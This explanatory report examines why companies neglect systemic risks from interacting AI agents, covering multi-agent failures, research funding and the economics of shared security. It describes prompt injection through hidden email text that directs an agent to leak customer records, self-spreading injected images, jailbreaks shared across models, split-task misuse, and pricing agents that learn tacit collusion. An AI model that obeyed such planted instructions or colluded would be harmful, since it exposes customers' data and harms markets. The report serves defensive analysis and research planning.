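# Commercial incentives and the neglect of systemic AI risks

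## How does a systemic AI risk differ from a threat to one company?

An AI agent is software that plans and takes actions, such as buying goods, writing code or sending messages, with little human supervision. Today's agents run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to interpret and produce language. Companies that build, deploy or protect agents have strong commercial reasons to deal with dangers to themselves and their customers, but weaker reasons to study the harms that can arise when many companies' agents interact, because much of the loss would fall on others.

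Several parties usually help build and deploy an AI agent. A foundation model provider trains a general AI model and sells access to it. A software company may then add instructions and tools, such as a link to a customer database or a payment account. The deployer, a company or a person, puts the finished agent to use. A few companies dominate the start of this chain. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how insurers could cover agents, estimates that three providers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) hold about 80% of the market. Three cloud companies supply roughly 60% of the computing, storage and networking that agents run on. Together, the agents that many different parties run, which interact directly or through shared services, make up an agent ecosystem.

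Suppose a retailer uses an agent to answer customers' emails and gives it access to the order database. An attacker sends an email containing instructions, in white text on a white background, to look up other customers' records and forward them to an outside address. The agent may comply because its language model receives the retailer's instructions and the attacker's email as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. This attack is called prompt injection. The loss falls on the retailer and the people in its database. The retailer can do a good deal to prevent it, such as limiting the agent to one customer's record at a time or having an employee approve anything sent outside the company.

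Suppose that thousands of manufacturers use AI purchasing agents, and a news report warns of a shortage of an electronic component. Each agent has instructions to keep its own factory supplied, so it orders early and orders extra. The price jumps, and the agents treat the increase as confirmation of the shortage and order more. Factories that need the part this week cannot get it, and their customers wait. This happens without an attack, and with every agent working as instructed. A manufacturer that tells its agent to hold back gets its own parts later without fixing the problem.

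The component market is hypothetical, but finance offers a precedent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes on 6 May 2010, while trading volume ran at almost eight times that of the previous day. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading programs did not start the crash but contributed to it. Those programs were far simpler than today's agents. The paper notes that this kind of instability can come from synchronisation, when many traders follow the same signal with similar strategies, and that it could become much worse if many seemingly independent agents rely on a few models to make their decisions.

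A leak of a retailer's customer records is a firm-level threat because the losses fall mainly on the company or its customers, and the company can largely reduce the danger itself. A market disruption is a systemic AI risk when it comes from shared dependence on the same systems or from interaction among agents, and its losses spread across many parties. The distinction doesn't depend on the size of the losses. A leak that bankrupts the retailer is still a firm-level threat, while a small rise in the price of petrol at every station in a country may be systemic.

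### Three sources of wide losses

Insurers care especially about the difference because a single cause that produces losses under many policies at once, which they call accumulation risk, can ruin them. For AI agents, Trout and colleagues trace this risk to single points of failure, weaknesses shared across deployments, and harmful behaviour that emerges from agents' interactions.

A single point of failure is one component on which many others depend, such as a cloud company or a widely used model. It can cause harm without failing. In 2025 OpenAI deliberately made its model GPT-4o more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later because many users found the model sycophantic, to the point of reinforcing delusions. Trout and colleagues add that a provider can change the risks of many businesses at once by retiring a model they rely on.

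Deployments from different suppliers can share a weakness. Some jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards, work on models from several developers. A flaw in the Model Context Protocol, a very common standard for connecting agents to tools and data, would expose agents whatever model they ran on. The common factor can also be legal, such as an appeal court ruling that raises the exposure of every company that deploys agents. For technical weaknesses, Trout and colleagues found only demonstrations, none of which had persisted or caused a major loss. They attribute this partly to the pace of the industry, because a hidden flaw has less time to do damage when developers rebuild much of the software every few months.

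Emergent behaviour can arise without any faulty component. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon pushed the price of a biology textbook to about $24 million by reacting to each other's prices. In early 2023, users coaxed Microsoft's Bing chatbot into an "evil" persona and posted the results online. The chatbot then retrieved those posts as context for later conversations, which made the persona easier to bring out again. Such episodes have so far been brief and done little damage, and Trout and colleagues say it is too early to estimate how often worse ones will occur.

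They use "systemic" only for emergent behaviour, whereas the definition above also includes shared dependence. Their division is still useful because the remedies differ. A backup supplier protects against a single point of failure but does little about a weakness that both suppliers have. With emergent behaviour, there may be nothing to replace or repair.

### How safe agents can form an unsafe group

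Hammond and colleagues sort failures between agents by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to fit their actions together. To demonstrate it, the researchers trained one language model on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. When paired, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

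Conflict, in the broad sense, covers any case in which agents with different goals reach one outcome when another would have left at least one of them better off and none worse off. Overfishing is the textbook example. Piatti and colleagues (2024) tested 15 language models on fishing, shared-pasture and pollution versions of the problem. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

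Collusion is cooperation where people want competition. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. Assad and colleagues (2020) found that margins rose by 28% where two stations competed, and by 9% across all markets with more than one station. Hammond and colleagues read this as strong evidence that the programs had learned to keep prices up. The evidence comes from prices, with no record of an agreement. That is much of the difficulty, because software can learn that matching a rival's high price is profitable without any instruction to collude.

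The driving result shows how a clash can happen but gives little evidence of how often it would, since the researchers built the clash into the training and the models are now old. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as agents get better at communicating. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, where what each agent pursues is in tension with what would be good for everyone. More capable agents may make those problems worse.

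Checking any one of these agents on its own would have found little wrong. The American driving model works fine in America, and the pricing program raises its owner's profits, as intended. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) calls security in such systems "non-compositional", meaning that safe parts do not guarantee a safe whole. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) concludes that effects have to be judged at the level of the entire system. Making each agent faithful to its owner's wishes is not enough either, because the owners' interests differ.

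Two further experiments show how a group of AI systems can go wrong even without clashing goals. Hammond and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. The model could still answer about 96% of factual questions about the articles after the first rewrites, but fewer than 60% by the eighth. An error rate that is tolerable in one step can thus become intolerable over a chain of steps. Jones and colleagues (2024) paired a capable model that had strict safeguards with a weaker model that had few. Each model alone succeeded in producing insecure code less than 3% of the time, but the pair succeeded 43% of the time when the work was divided between them. Because a malicious person has to divide the work, this result is more relevant to misuse than to accidents.

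### Externalities, public goods and liability

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who had no part in the decision that caused it. A manufacturer that uses an AI purchasing agent gets the whole benefit of faster buying, but if the agent helps to disrupt the market, nearly all of the damage falls on others.

Prevention has the opposite problem, because its benefits spread to other companies. Suppose one company pays for research into how purchasing agents set off shortages, and publishes a way to stop them. Every other company can then use the method. Economists call something a public good when everyone can use it without exhausting it and it is hard to exclude those who did not pay. Trout and colleagues apply the term to the modelling of accumulation risk, which would help everyone but which no single firm has enough reason to fund. They argue that insurers should step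 in, and the lead author works for a company that underwrites AI, but the economic reasoning does not depend on either fact.

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Where it works, it makes the company responsible pay for an externality. Air Canada had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had invented, and the case was simple because it involved one airline and one false statement to a customer. A factory that stood idle because of the component shortage would have a harder case, because it would have to show which of several thousand buyers had caused which part of its loss.

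### What "systemic risk" means in EU law

The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines it as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the products and services that depend on the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Providers of these models have extra duties.

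The Act starts from what a single model can do, whereas this report starts from the links among many systems. The report's meaning is closer to the one in finance, where a standard definition contrasts the breakdown of an entire system with the breakdown of its parts. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) recounts that definition and calls the Act's too narrow, saying that the risks it leaves out include interactions among agents. The EU's code of practice for model providers, from July 2025, specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

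A risk can be systemic in one of these two senses without being systemic in the other. A leading model that helped one person to make a pathogen would present a systemic risk under the Act, even if no other agent were involved. Thousands of purchasing agents running on modest older models could disrupt a market and still fall outside the Act's definition. Both senses apply when a danger specific to the most capable models spreads through everything that runs on them. The Act does take some account of interaction, since its definition of foreseeable misuse includes interaction with other AI systems. Hacker and colleagues accept that there are good practical reasons to put the heaviest duties on a few large models, such as a clear rule and a lighter burden on small firms. They object that the Act treats this choice about whom to regulate as if it settled where systemic risk can arise.

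### A difference of degree

Many dangers fall between the retailer's leak and the disrupted market, such as an outage at one foundation model provider. The provider loses business during an outage, so it has good reason to prevent one, and a deployer can protect itself by keeping a second provider ready. Trout and colleagues report that most application developers already do. In these respects the outage looks like a firm-level threat with many victims. But if thousands of deployers switch in the same minute, they may overload the second provider too, and no deployer can prevent that alone. Trout and colleagues therefore want common protocols that would spread the demand across providers.

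A flaw in Agentforce, a product from the software company Salesforce that lets businesses run their own AI agents, was closer to a firm-level threat than a systemic one. It affected every Agentforce agent and could have exposed confidential customer records, but for each business the danger was an ordinary data leak. The flaw was widespread because the businesses shared a supplier. This also meant that Salesforce could fix it for all of them, and it risked losing customers if it didn't.

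Even the white text in the retailer's email can become a systemic risk if it spreads between agents. Researchers have built hidden instructions that make an agent pass them on to the next agent it communicates with. Gu and colleagues (2024), as described by Hammond and colleagues, showed that a single doctored image could spread this way through a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps grew with the logarithm of the network's size, so a network ten times larger took only a few more steps. A retailer that blocks such a message protects its own records and those of every company its agent writes to, but those companies don't pay it for that protection.

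## How much research goes to risks that arise between agents, and is it too little?

Multi-agent safety is research on harms that arise from interactions among AI systems. The field appears to be small, judging by counts of papers, an estimate of how many people work in it and the budgets of a few grant programmes. It is harder to say whether the field is too small, because that depends on how dangerous the interactions are and how much further research could reduce the danger.

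### Papers and people

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) is the most direct count, but it is now more than two years old. It covers research by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind from January 2022 to July 2024 on building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accident. Delaney, Guest and Williams found 80 papers and sorted them into 11 approaches.

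| Approach | Papers |
|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback (training models on people's judgements of their answers) | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its answers) | 19 |
| Robustness (reliable behaviour on unusual inputs) | 10 |
| Safety evaluations (tests for dangerous abilities) | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design (new kinds of AI that are safer from the start) | 2 |
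| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment (models made to misbehave so that researchers can study them) | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AI systems | 0 |

The search rules partly explain why the count for multi-agent safety was zero. A paper qualified if one of the companies had published it on its website or if its first author listed one of them as an affiliation. The researchers looked for the second kind by searching a preprint server for titles containing certain safety terms. They then put each paper only in the category that fit best.

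Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that these rules missed relevant work at DeepMind. They missed "Melting Pot 2.0", which covers DeepMind's simulated situations for testing whether agents cooperate, because its title contains none of the search terms. They missed other papers because the first author was from elsewhere or DeepMind's website didn't link to them. DeepMind also had a game theory and multi-agent team that did not describe its work in terms of safety. Delaney and colleagues cite four missed papers from the period they studied. Adding these would raise multi-agent safety to about 5% of the total, more than honesty research. This figure is generous, because some of the four are only partly about safety and looser rules would have added papers to the other categories too.

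The count also leaves out research the companies did not publish, and work on the settings in which AI operates, such as using AI to strengthen cyber defences. It ends before companies began to deploy agents widely. It is best read as a record of what three companies published when their main products were chatbots.

A larger study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), covers research up to March 2025 but addresses a different question. The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. With the help of an OpenAI model, they identified 1,178 papers about safety or reliability, 383 of them from the companies. The companies' research focused increasingly on the period before release, particularly on testing and alignment (getting a model to act as intended).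 Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with a group of high-stakes subjects including persuasion, misinformation, medicine, finance and invented facts.

Agents from different companies mostly meet after release, so a preference for work done before release probably means their interactions also get little attention. This is an inference from the general pattern, since none of those high-stakes subjects is interaction between agents.

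The universities did hardly better, with 6% of their papers on the same subjects. Such a small gap between companies and universities suggests that commercial motives are not the whole explanation. Lack of data may be another cause. Strauss and colleagues point out that companies hold the records of how people use their models and how the models fail, and that outside researchers see very little of this. The problem is worse for research on interactions between agents, because an academic studying how purchasing agents react to one another would need records from several companies.

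Trout and colleagues expect that no more than fifty people worldwide study emergent multi-agent failures full-time. This is an informed guess and covers only part of the field, since it leaves out part-time researchers and people who study shared dependence or design secure ways for agents to communicate. Even if the true number were four times as high, the field would be no bigger than a large university department.

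### What companies stand to gain

Delaney and colleagues also asked which approaches companies had reason to pursue, partly to allow for unpublished research. They considered how each approach affects a company's reputation, whether it helps the company meet regulations, and whether it makes products more useful. Training on human feedback, which began as a safety technique, does well by these standards because it also makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to embarrass their makers. It accounts for the largest group of papers in their count.

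Concern for their reputation gives companies little reason to work on multi-agent safety. When one AI system fails, the public can trace the failure to its developer, but when a failure arises from several companies' systems, there may be no obvious company to blame. The same difficulty makes it harder for regulators to write rules, so companies have less reason to prepare for them. Usefulness is a stronger incentive, because customers will value agents that deal well with other agents.

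Rival developers would also have to cooperate to test how their agents behave together, which could expose trade secrets or raise concerns under competition law. The law permits some cooperation of this kind, for instance on standards, and several leading developers already belong to a joint safety body, the Frontier Model Forum. Still, Delaney and colleagues named multi-agent safety, model organisms and safety by design as three little-studied approaches that companies were unlikely to gain much more reason to pursue.

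A company gains if its agents can agree on a delivery date with a supplier's agents. It gains little from finding out that its customers' pricing agents have learned to keep prices high, and the customers may prefer not to know. Commercial demand should therefore produce research on coordination failures sooner than research on collusion between agents.

Delaney and colleagues also left the values of a company's staff and leaders out of their analysis, because they couldn't tell how those values would affect the choice of research and thought profit might come to matter more as the stakes grew. But they noted that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind were on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a non-profit that supports research on cooperation among AI systems. They took this as a sign that the companies' leaders were more interested in the subject than the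 publication record suggested.

### Grants

In June 2026 Google DeepMind, the Cooperative AI Foundation, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) offered up to $10 million for outside research on multi-agent safety, with support from Google's charitable arm, Google.org. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) argues that no laboratory can solve the problem alone and that tools for predicting and measuring how groups of agents behave do not yet exist.

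The money is for four kinds of work:

- realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces;
- the science of agent networks, including how abilities emerge in groups and how networks fail;
- stress tests of the systems by which agents prove their identity, build a reputation and make commitments;
- ways to monitor large populations of agents and limit the harm they do together.

Under the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, exploratory projects can receive up to $300,000 and more ambitious ones up to $1 million, over one or two years. Companies may take part but may not lead. One criterion is "philanthropic fit", for which reviewers ask whether a failure of markets, coordination or incentives makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem. The funders thus expect companies to deal with some multi-agent problems and want to pay only for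 work on the rest. Applications closed on 8 August, and the funders planned to announce their decisions in autumn 2026.

If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, including computing, the full $10 million would pay for 25 people for two years, a large addition to a field of around fifty. The money alone would not give those people a career, because the grants last at most two years and Schmidt Sciences pays its large multi-year awards one year at a time, depending on progress. Support for newcomers is also limited. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, each student gets $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and $600 for wellbeing and productivity, but no tuition or living stipend.

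ARIA's own programme, Scaling Trust, is several times larger, at nearly £50 million, but has a different purpose. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* describes the goal as enabling agents to "securely coordinate, negotiate, and verify with one another on our behalf". The agency funds open-source tools and basic research, and plans three research centres. It is also building an "Arena" in which agents and tools will compete under attack. ARIA first planned to open the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to do so in early 2027.

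ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven teams in the first group of toolmakers. One is designing ways to automatically create interaction protocols, the rules by which agents deal with each other. Another is building an agent that looks for security flaws in such protocols, and a third is putting watermarks in robots' movements. Two more teams work on theory, including models that learn to give a checkable proof with each answer.

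Most of this would help an agent verify whom it is dealing with and whether the other side has done what it agreed to do. That should make fraud and some attacks harder. It would do little for the manufacturers whose purchasing agents cause a component shortage, since those agents are all genuine and pay for what they order. So only part of the £50 million goes to understanding how groups of honest agents fail. Adding the two budgets together may also count some money twice, because ARIA is a partner in the $10 million call.

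### Multi-agent work inside the companies

The companies have done more of their own research since 2024. Google DeepMind's *AI Agent Traps* catalogues ways an agent's surroundings can mislead it, including traps that affect many agents at once by crowding a shared resource or setting off a chain reaction. Its paper *Distributional AGI Safety* considers what would follow if highly capable AI emerged from a network of specialised agents instead of a single model. Microsoft tested large-scale interactions among agents and found dangers that appeared only in the network, such as self-spreading messages, false information that grew as agents repeated it, and attacks that passed unnoticed through a chain of agents. Anthropic's service for running teams of agents limits how far agents can delegate and how many can run in one session.

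The commercial value of this kind of work can vary greatly with who owns the agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation notes that most current cases involve a team of agents directed by one person or organisation. A company that sells such a team has ordinary reasons to keep it from failing, because the customer will notice and know whom to blame. By the definitions used here, a failure inside the team is usually a firm-level threat. The incentive to prevent failures weakens when the agents have different owners, as in the hypothetical component market.

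A new count of papers with "multi-agent" in the title would therefore show growth without showing whether research had moved towards systemic risks. Two statements from 2026 suggest that research has not moved far. Google DeepMind wrote that most safety evaluations still analyse models in isolation. Trout and colleagues found that most red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, does the same. They add that current safeguards against shared failures, such as limits on how often a customer can call a model, exist mainly to help individual organisations manage their load. None of the large safety efforts they reviewed tries to model or track failures across populations of agents.

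### The case for the present share

Research on multi-agent risks is a small field, but it is too small only if moving a researcher into it from single-agent work would prevent more harm. There are good reasons to think such a move might prevent less.

Single AI systems are already doing damage, and Trout and colleagues describe how the worst incidents grew from invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. Researchers can measure how often a model makes a given error and check whether a change has reduced it. Failures between agents have so far been short-lived, and none has caused a catastrophic loss. Some of the oddest, which caused little loss, occurred on social networks built for AI agents, where the agents started what they called a religion and advised one another on how to handle their users' requests. Some agents kept conversations and joint projects going for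 at least nine days without human oversight.

Making individual agents more secure also protects the agents they communicate with. Suppose each agent that accepts a malicious message sends it to five others. If 80% of agents refuse such messages, each infected agent infects one other on average, and the outbreak dies out at any higher rate of refusal. In general, if each infected agent sends the message to *R* others and a share *p* of them refuse it, the outbreak shrinks when *R*(1 − *p*) is less than 1. Every company wants its own agents to refuse these messages, to protect its records. Ordinary product security could therefore end this systemic danger without any research on groups of agents.

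The calculation assumes that agents refuse independently of each other. If a third of them run on one model and someone finds a message that the model always accepts, *p* falls for that whole third at once. The argument also applies only to dangers that a single agent can refuse, so it does not cover the component shortage.

Some problems between agents may disappear as models improve. Hammond and colleagues expect this of miscoordination but are less hopeful about conflict and collusion. The possibility is therefore more a reason to choose carefully which multi-agent problems to study than a reason to keep the field small.

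The case for waiting is persuasive for experiments on particular models, because the ecosystem is still forming and results about groups of today's models may not apply to the agents that companies use in 2030. It is less persuasive for research on the systems that agents will use to identify and pay each other, because a standard becomes expensive to change once thousands of companies depend on it. Google DeepMind gives the chance to build in safety "from the very beginning" as a reason to fund the research now. Test environments and trained researchers also take years to produce, so the field will not be ready for the first serious accident if it waits until then to start.

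### How dangerous experts think it is

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts in 37 countries to rate 24 risks, including risks from multi-agent interactions. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own, over three rounds from September to November 2025. For each risk, the participants who said they had relevant knowledge divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

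Multi-agent risks ranked outside the top five both for expected severity and when all participants chose the three risks that worried them most. The top five for expected severity were dangerous capabilities, competition among developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information.

The ratings were still high in absolute terms. Participants put the chance of catastrophe above 5% for each of the 24 risks, even if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. Only five risks stayed above 10% in that scenario. Multi-agent risks were not among them, so their rating was between 5% and 10%. Even if a catastrophe meant a loss of only $100 billion, a 5% chance of one over five years would be an expected loss of $5 billion. A $10 million research programme would pay for itself if it reduced that expected loss by 0.2%, or by 2% if the experts' figure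 were ten times too high.

This arithmetic applies equally well to the other 23 risks, so it supports more spending on AI safety in general but doesn't show that multi-agent safety deserves a bigger share. Saeri and colleagues asked how bad each risk was, but not how much anyone could do about it or at what cost. They also warn that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues.

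The ranking is hard to interpret because harm that begins with an interaction between agents can be counted under another risk. One participant called multi-agent systems more a catalyst of other risks than a risk of their own, and thought that tools for understanding models and proper controls on deployed systems could deal with dangers such as agents inventing private languages or coordinating a cyberattack. Another feared that people could lose control over important decisions through millions of interacting agents, because society would depend on the system too heavily to switch it off. The two disagree about how serious the problem is, but on either view some of the damage from interactions would count towards cyberattacks or the loss of human control, and the multi-agent category would look milder than it is.

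Of the study's 272 participants, 109 claimed expertise in multi-agent risks, compared with 84 for weapons and cyberattacks. That figure may matter more to funders than the study's more prominent ones. Participants judged their own expertise, and for many, multi-agent risk was probably one subject among several. Even so, if only about fifty people in the world work on emergent failures full-time, many of those who know the subject must spend most of their time on something else. New money could bring some of them into the field without waiting for students to graduate.

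The evidence seems to support a modest increase in research on risks between agents. Very few people study the dangers that single-agent research cannot address, such as collusion and self-reinforcing shortages, and better models may not fix them. The case for a large shift is weaker, because nobody has shown that these dangers are common or that research can reduce them at a reasonable cost.

### Data that would settle the matter

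The most informative experiment would test how well results from single agents predict the behavior of a group. Researchers would test agents one at a time, use the scores to forecast how a mixed group would behave in a simulated market, and then run the group. If the forecasts were good, research on single agents would cover most of the danger, and the present division of effort would be about right. That division would not be right if agents with excellent scores still caused shortages or kept prices high. The virtual marketplaces in the $10 million call would suit this experiment if they included agents from competing companies.

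Someone would have to map the real ecosystem to learn how often the conditions for failure occur outside the laboratory, since an experiment can't show this. Trout and colleagues say such a map should include the share of agents that rely on the same model providers, cloud companies, tools and data sources, which agents communicate with which, and how much traffic passes between them. They say that nobody tracks these things systematically at present. Reports of near misses would also help, because researchers have few disasters to learn from. If near misses rose faster than the number of agents, that would suggest that interactions were becoming more dangerous and not just more common.

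Repeating the paper count for the years since 2024 would also be useful. The new count should be based on reading whole papers, not just searching their titles, and should separate work on one owner's team of agents from work on agents with different owners.

The applications to the $10 million call already give the funders some evidence of whether more money would help. If reviewers rejected many proposals they thought worth funding, lack of money is holding the field back. If they struggled to find enough good proposals, the field is short of researchers or workable ideas, and a larger budget would achieve little at first.

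## Why do connected companies spend too little on safety that others share?

American banks once spent less than British banks on security and suffered much less fraud at their cash machines. Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), traced the difference to the rules for disputed withdrawals. An American bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, so the banks grew careless and epidemics of fraud followed. The comparison covers only a few countries, which differed in other ways too, but it rules out low spending as the cause of the British fraud. British banks spent their security money badly because customers bore the losses.

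Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, also described an attack from early 2000, in which hackers took over many ordinary computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. The economist Hal Varian had pointed out that a computer's owner might happily pay $100 for software to protect the machine, but would be unlikely to pay even $1 to stop it from being used against Amazon or Microsoft. Anderson and Moore generalized from such cases in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), arguing that systems are especially likely to fail when the person guarding them does not suffer when they fail.

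A retailer's AI agent that spreads a malicious message to its suppliers' agents is like one of those computers. The retailer may not notice, because the agent can keep answering customers normally.

Competition for market position makes this worse. Many software products become more useful as more people use them, so the company that gets ahead early may dominate for years. Anderson thought it perfectly rational in such markets to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". A company that wants its platform to become the standard also has to attract outside developers, and strict security makes their work harder. Anderson and Moore observed that platform companies therefore tend to ignore security at first and add it after they have won the market, often in a form that also locks customers in. If the companies now competing to host and connect AI agents do the same, they will add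 shared safety measures late, when the standards are hard to change.

### All the firms, the weakest or the best

How much a company neglects shared safety depends on how the efforts of different companies combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) compares three cases, in which safety depends on the total effort, on the effort of whoever does least, or on that of whoever does most. Anderson and Moore illustrate these with a medieval city. In a long war of attrition, the city's safety depends on what all its citizens contribute. In a siege where each family guards one stretch of wall, it depends on the laziest family. If single combat settles the war, it depends on the city's best knight.

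Under total effort, the party with the most to gain per unit of cost does all the work. Suppose two firms can test a shared payment system for flaws. The first would want 10 weeks of testing if it had to do it all, and the second would want 6. If the first firm does 10 weeks, the second has no reason to add any. If the second does some testing, the first does less, and the total stays at 10. That is more than the second firm wants, so it stops testing.

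Ten weeks is too little for the two firms together, because the first firm stops testing when another week would cost it more than it would gain. The gap grows with the number of firms. Suppose 20 identical firms depend on the system and each week of testing removes the same small share of the remaining risk. A firm acting alone stops when the remaining risk is too small to justify another week. That week is worth 20 times as much to the whole group, so the group should continue until the risk is one-twentieth as high. Varian also showed that the wrong firm may do the safety work. For instance, an online marketplace might care most about runaway orders, while the foundation model provider could prevent them more cheaply.

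The hypothetical component shortage is a case of total effort, because every manufacturer that holds back an order relieves the market a little. Reporting near misses is another case, because each report adds to what everyone knows.

Other dangers depend on the least careful company. If several companies' agents can all write to one shared database, an attacker will go through that company. The others then have no reason to be much more careful than it is, so the company with the least to gain from safety sets the level for all. Any common level of care from zero up to that company's preferred level is stable, since no company gains by moving away from it alone. Adding companies usually reduces safety, because a larger group is more likely to include one for which care is very expensive. When safety depends on total effort, adding companies usually increases it, because a larger group is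 more likely to include one that can supply safety cheaply.

When all the companies are identical, however, the best stable level of safety spending in the weakest-firm case is also the best level for the group. The companies may still get stuck at a lower level, but their interests don't conflict, and each mainly needs confidence that the others will also spend at the higher level.

Research is closest to the best-effort case, in which safety depends on the party that does the most. Once one company has found a flaw in the Model Context Protocol and published a fix, a second company that finds the same flaw adds nothing. In Varian's model, one party pays while the others wait, and total spending is too low, as in the total-effort case.

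If safety depends on the weakest firm, a leading company that acts first and visibly takes great care encourages the others to match it, up to the level each would choose for itself, and the group reaches the best of its stable outcomes. If safety depends on total effort or on the best firm, a company can gain by announcing early that it will do nothing, because another company may then have to pay for safety. Varian found that in those cases, moving in turn never produces more safety than moving at the same time, and sometimes produces less. A company's public pledge to secure its own agents may therefore encourage others to do the same, whereas a pledge to fund research may lead them to do less.

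### Protection against an infected partner

Varian's firms share one system that either works or fails. Companies that use agents are more likely to have separate systems, where a problem in one can spread to the others. Kunreuther and Heal modelled this situation with airlines in *Interdependent Security* (2002). An airline that screens the bags it checks in can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 travelled in a bag from Malta through Frankfurt to Heathrow, where it was loaded onto the plane. Nobody inspected the bag at Frankfurt or Heathrow.

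Suppose two firms' agents exchange messages, and a successful attack would cost either firm 100. An unprotected firm has a 20% chance of suffering a direct attack and a 10% chance of infecting its partner. Protection stops the direct attack and prevents the firm from infecting its partner, but does not stop infection from the partner. A second attack on the same firm does no further damage.

If neither firm protects itself, each expects to lose 28. Direct attack accounts for 20 of this (a 20% chance of losing 100). Infection adds only 8, because the 10% chance of losing 100 matters only in the 80% of cases where a direct attack has not already done the damage. The table gives one firm's expected cost, including what it pays for protection.

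| The firm's choice | Its partner protects | Its partner does not |
|---|---|---|
| Protect, at a price of 25 | 25 | 35 |
| Protect, at a price of 19 | 19 | 29 |
| Do not protect | 20 | 28 |

If protection costs 25, each firm does better without it, whatever the other does. So neither buys it, and each expects to lose 28, although both would be better off if both paid the 25. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Agreeing to buy protection does not help unless the agreement is binding, because each firm would gain by breaking it.

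When protection costs 19, it leaves a firm 1 better off if its partner is also protected and 1 worse off if its partner is not. The pair can therefore settle with both firms protected or with neither, because neither firm gains by changing alone. If each expects the other to do nothing, both stay unprotected and each loses 9 more than if both were protected.

The remedy depends on the price of protection. If protection costs 19, a fine or subsidy of slightly more than 1 would persuade one firm to protect itself. The other firm would follow without help, and the government could then withdraw the incentive. If protection costs 25, a fine would have to exceed 7 to get the first firm to act, and it would have to stay above 5 to keep the firms protected.

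An industry can also push its own members to spend more on shared safety. Kunreuther and Heal suggested that the airlines' trade association could require its members to screen bags and let them refuse bags from airlines that did not. A marketplace for AI agents could make a similar rule about which agents it admits.

### From two firms to fifty

With two firms, both outcomes are stable only at prices between 18 and 20, since a firm will buy protection at any price below 18, whatever the other firm does. The range widens as more firms connect. Kunreuther and Heal compared airlines with networked computers. A bomb can explode only once, so a dangerous bag threatens one plane however many airlines there are. But a computer virus copies itself, so each unprotected machine threatens all the others.

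Let *n* be the number of firms in the network. A protected firm has a 0.9 probability of escaping infection from any one unprotected partner, and a 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ probability of escaping it from all *n* − 1 of them. Protection is valuable only if the firm escapes infection, so its expected value is 20 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹.

| Number of firms | Chance that a protected firm is infected if no others protect | Most it would pay for protection |
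|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 18 |
| 10 | 61% | 7.7 |
| 20 | 86% | 2.7 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.1 |

If none of 50 firms is protected, each is almost certain to be infected even if it buys protection, so it would pay almost nothing for it. If the other 49 were all protected, the last firm would pay up to 20. In a larger group, more firms must also be brought in before the rest will join voluntarily. At a price of 10, a firm in the group of 50 wants protection only if no more than six of the others lack it, so someone would have to bring in 43 firms first.

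These figures depend on three assumptions that may not hold for agents. The first is that a firm can suffer the loss only once. This is reasonable for a plane crash or a bankruptcy, but two leaks of different records may do twice the damage of one. If losses add up, protection is worth 20 to a firm whatever the others do, and the collapse shown in the table does not occur. The prisoner's dilemma at a price of 25 remains, because a firm still ignores the harm it does to its partners.

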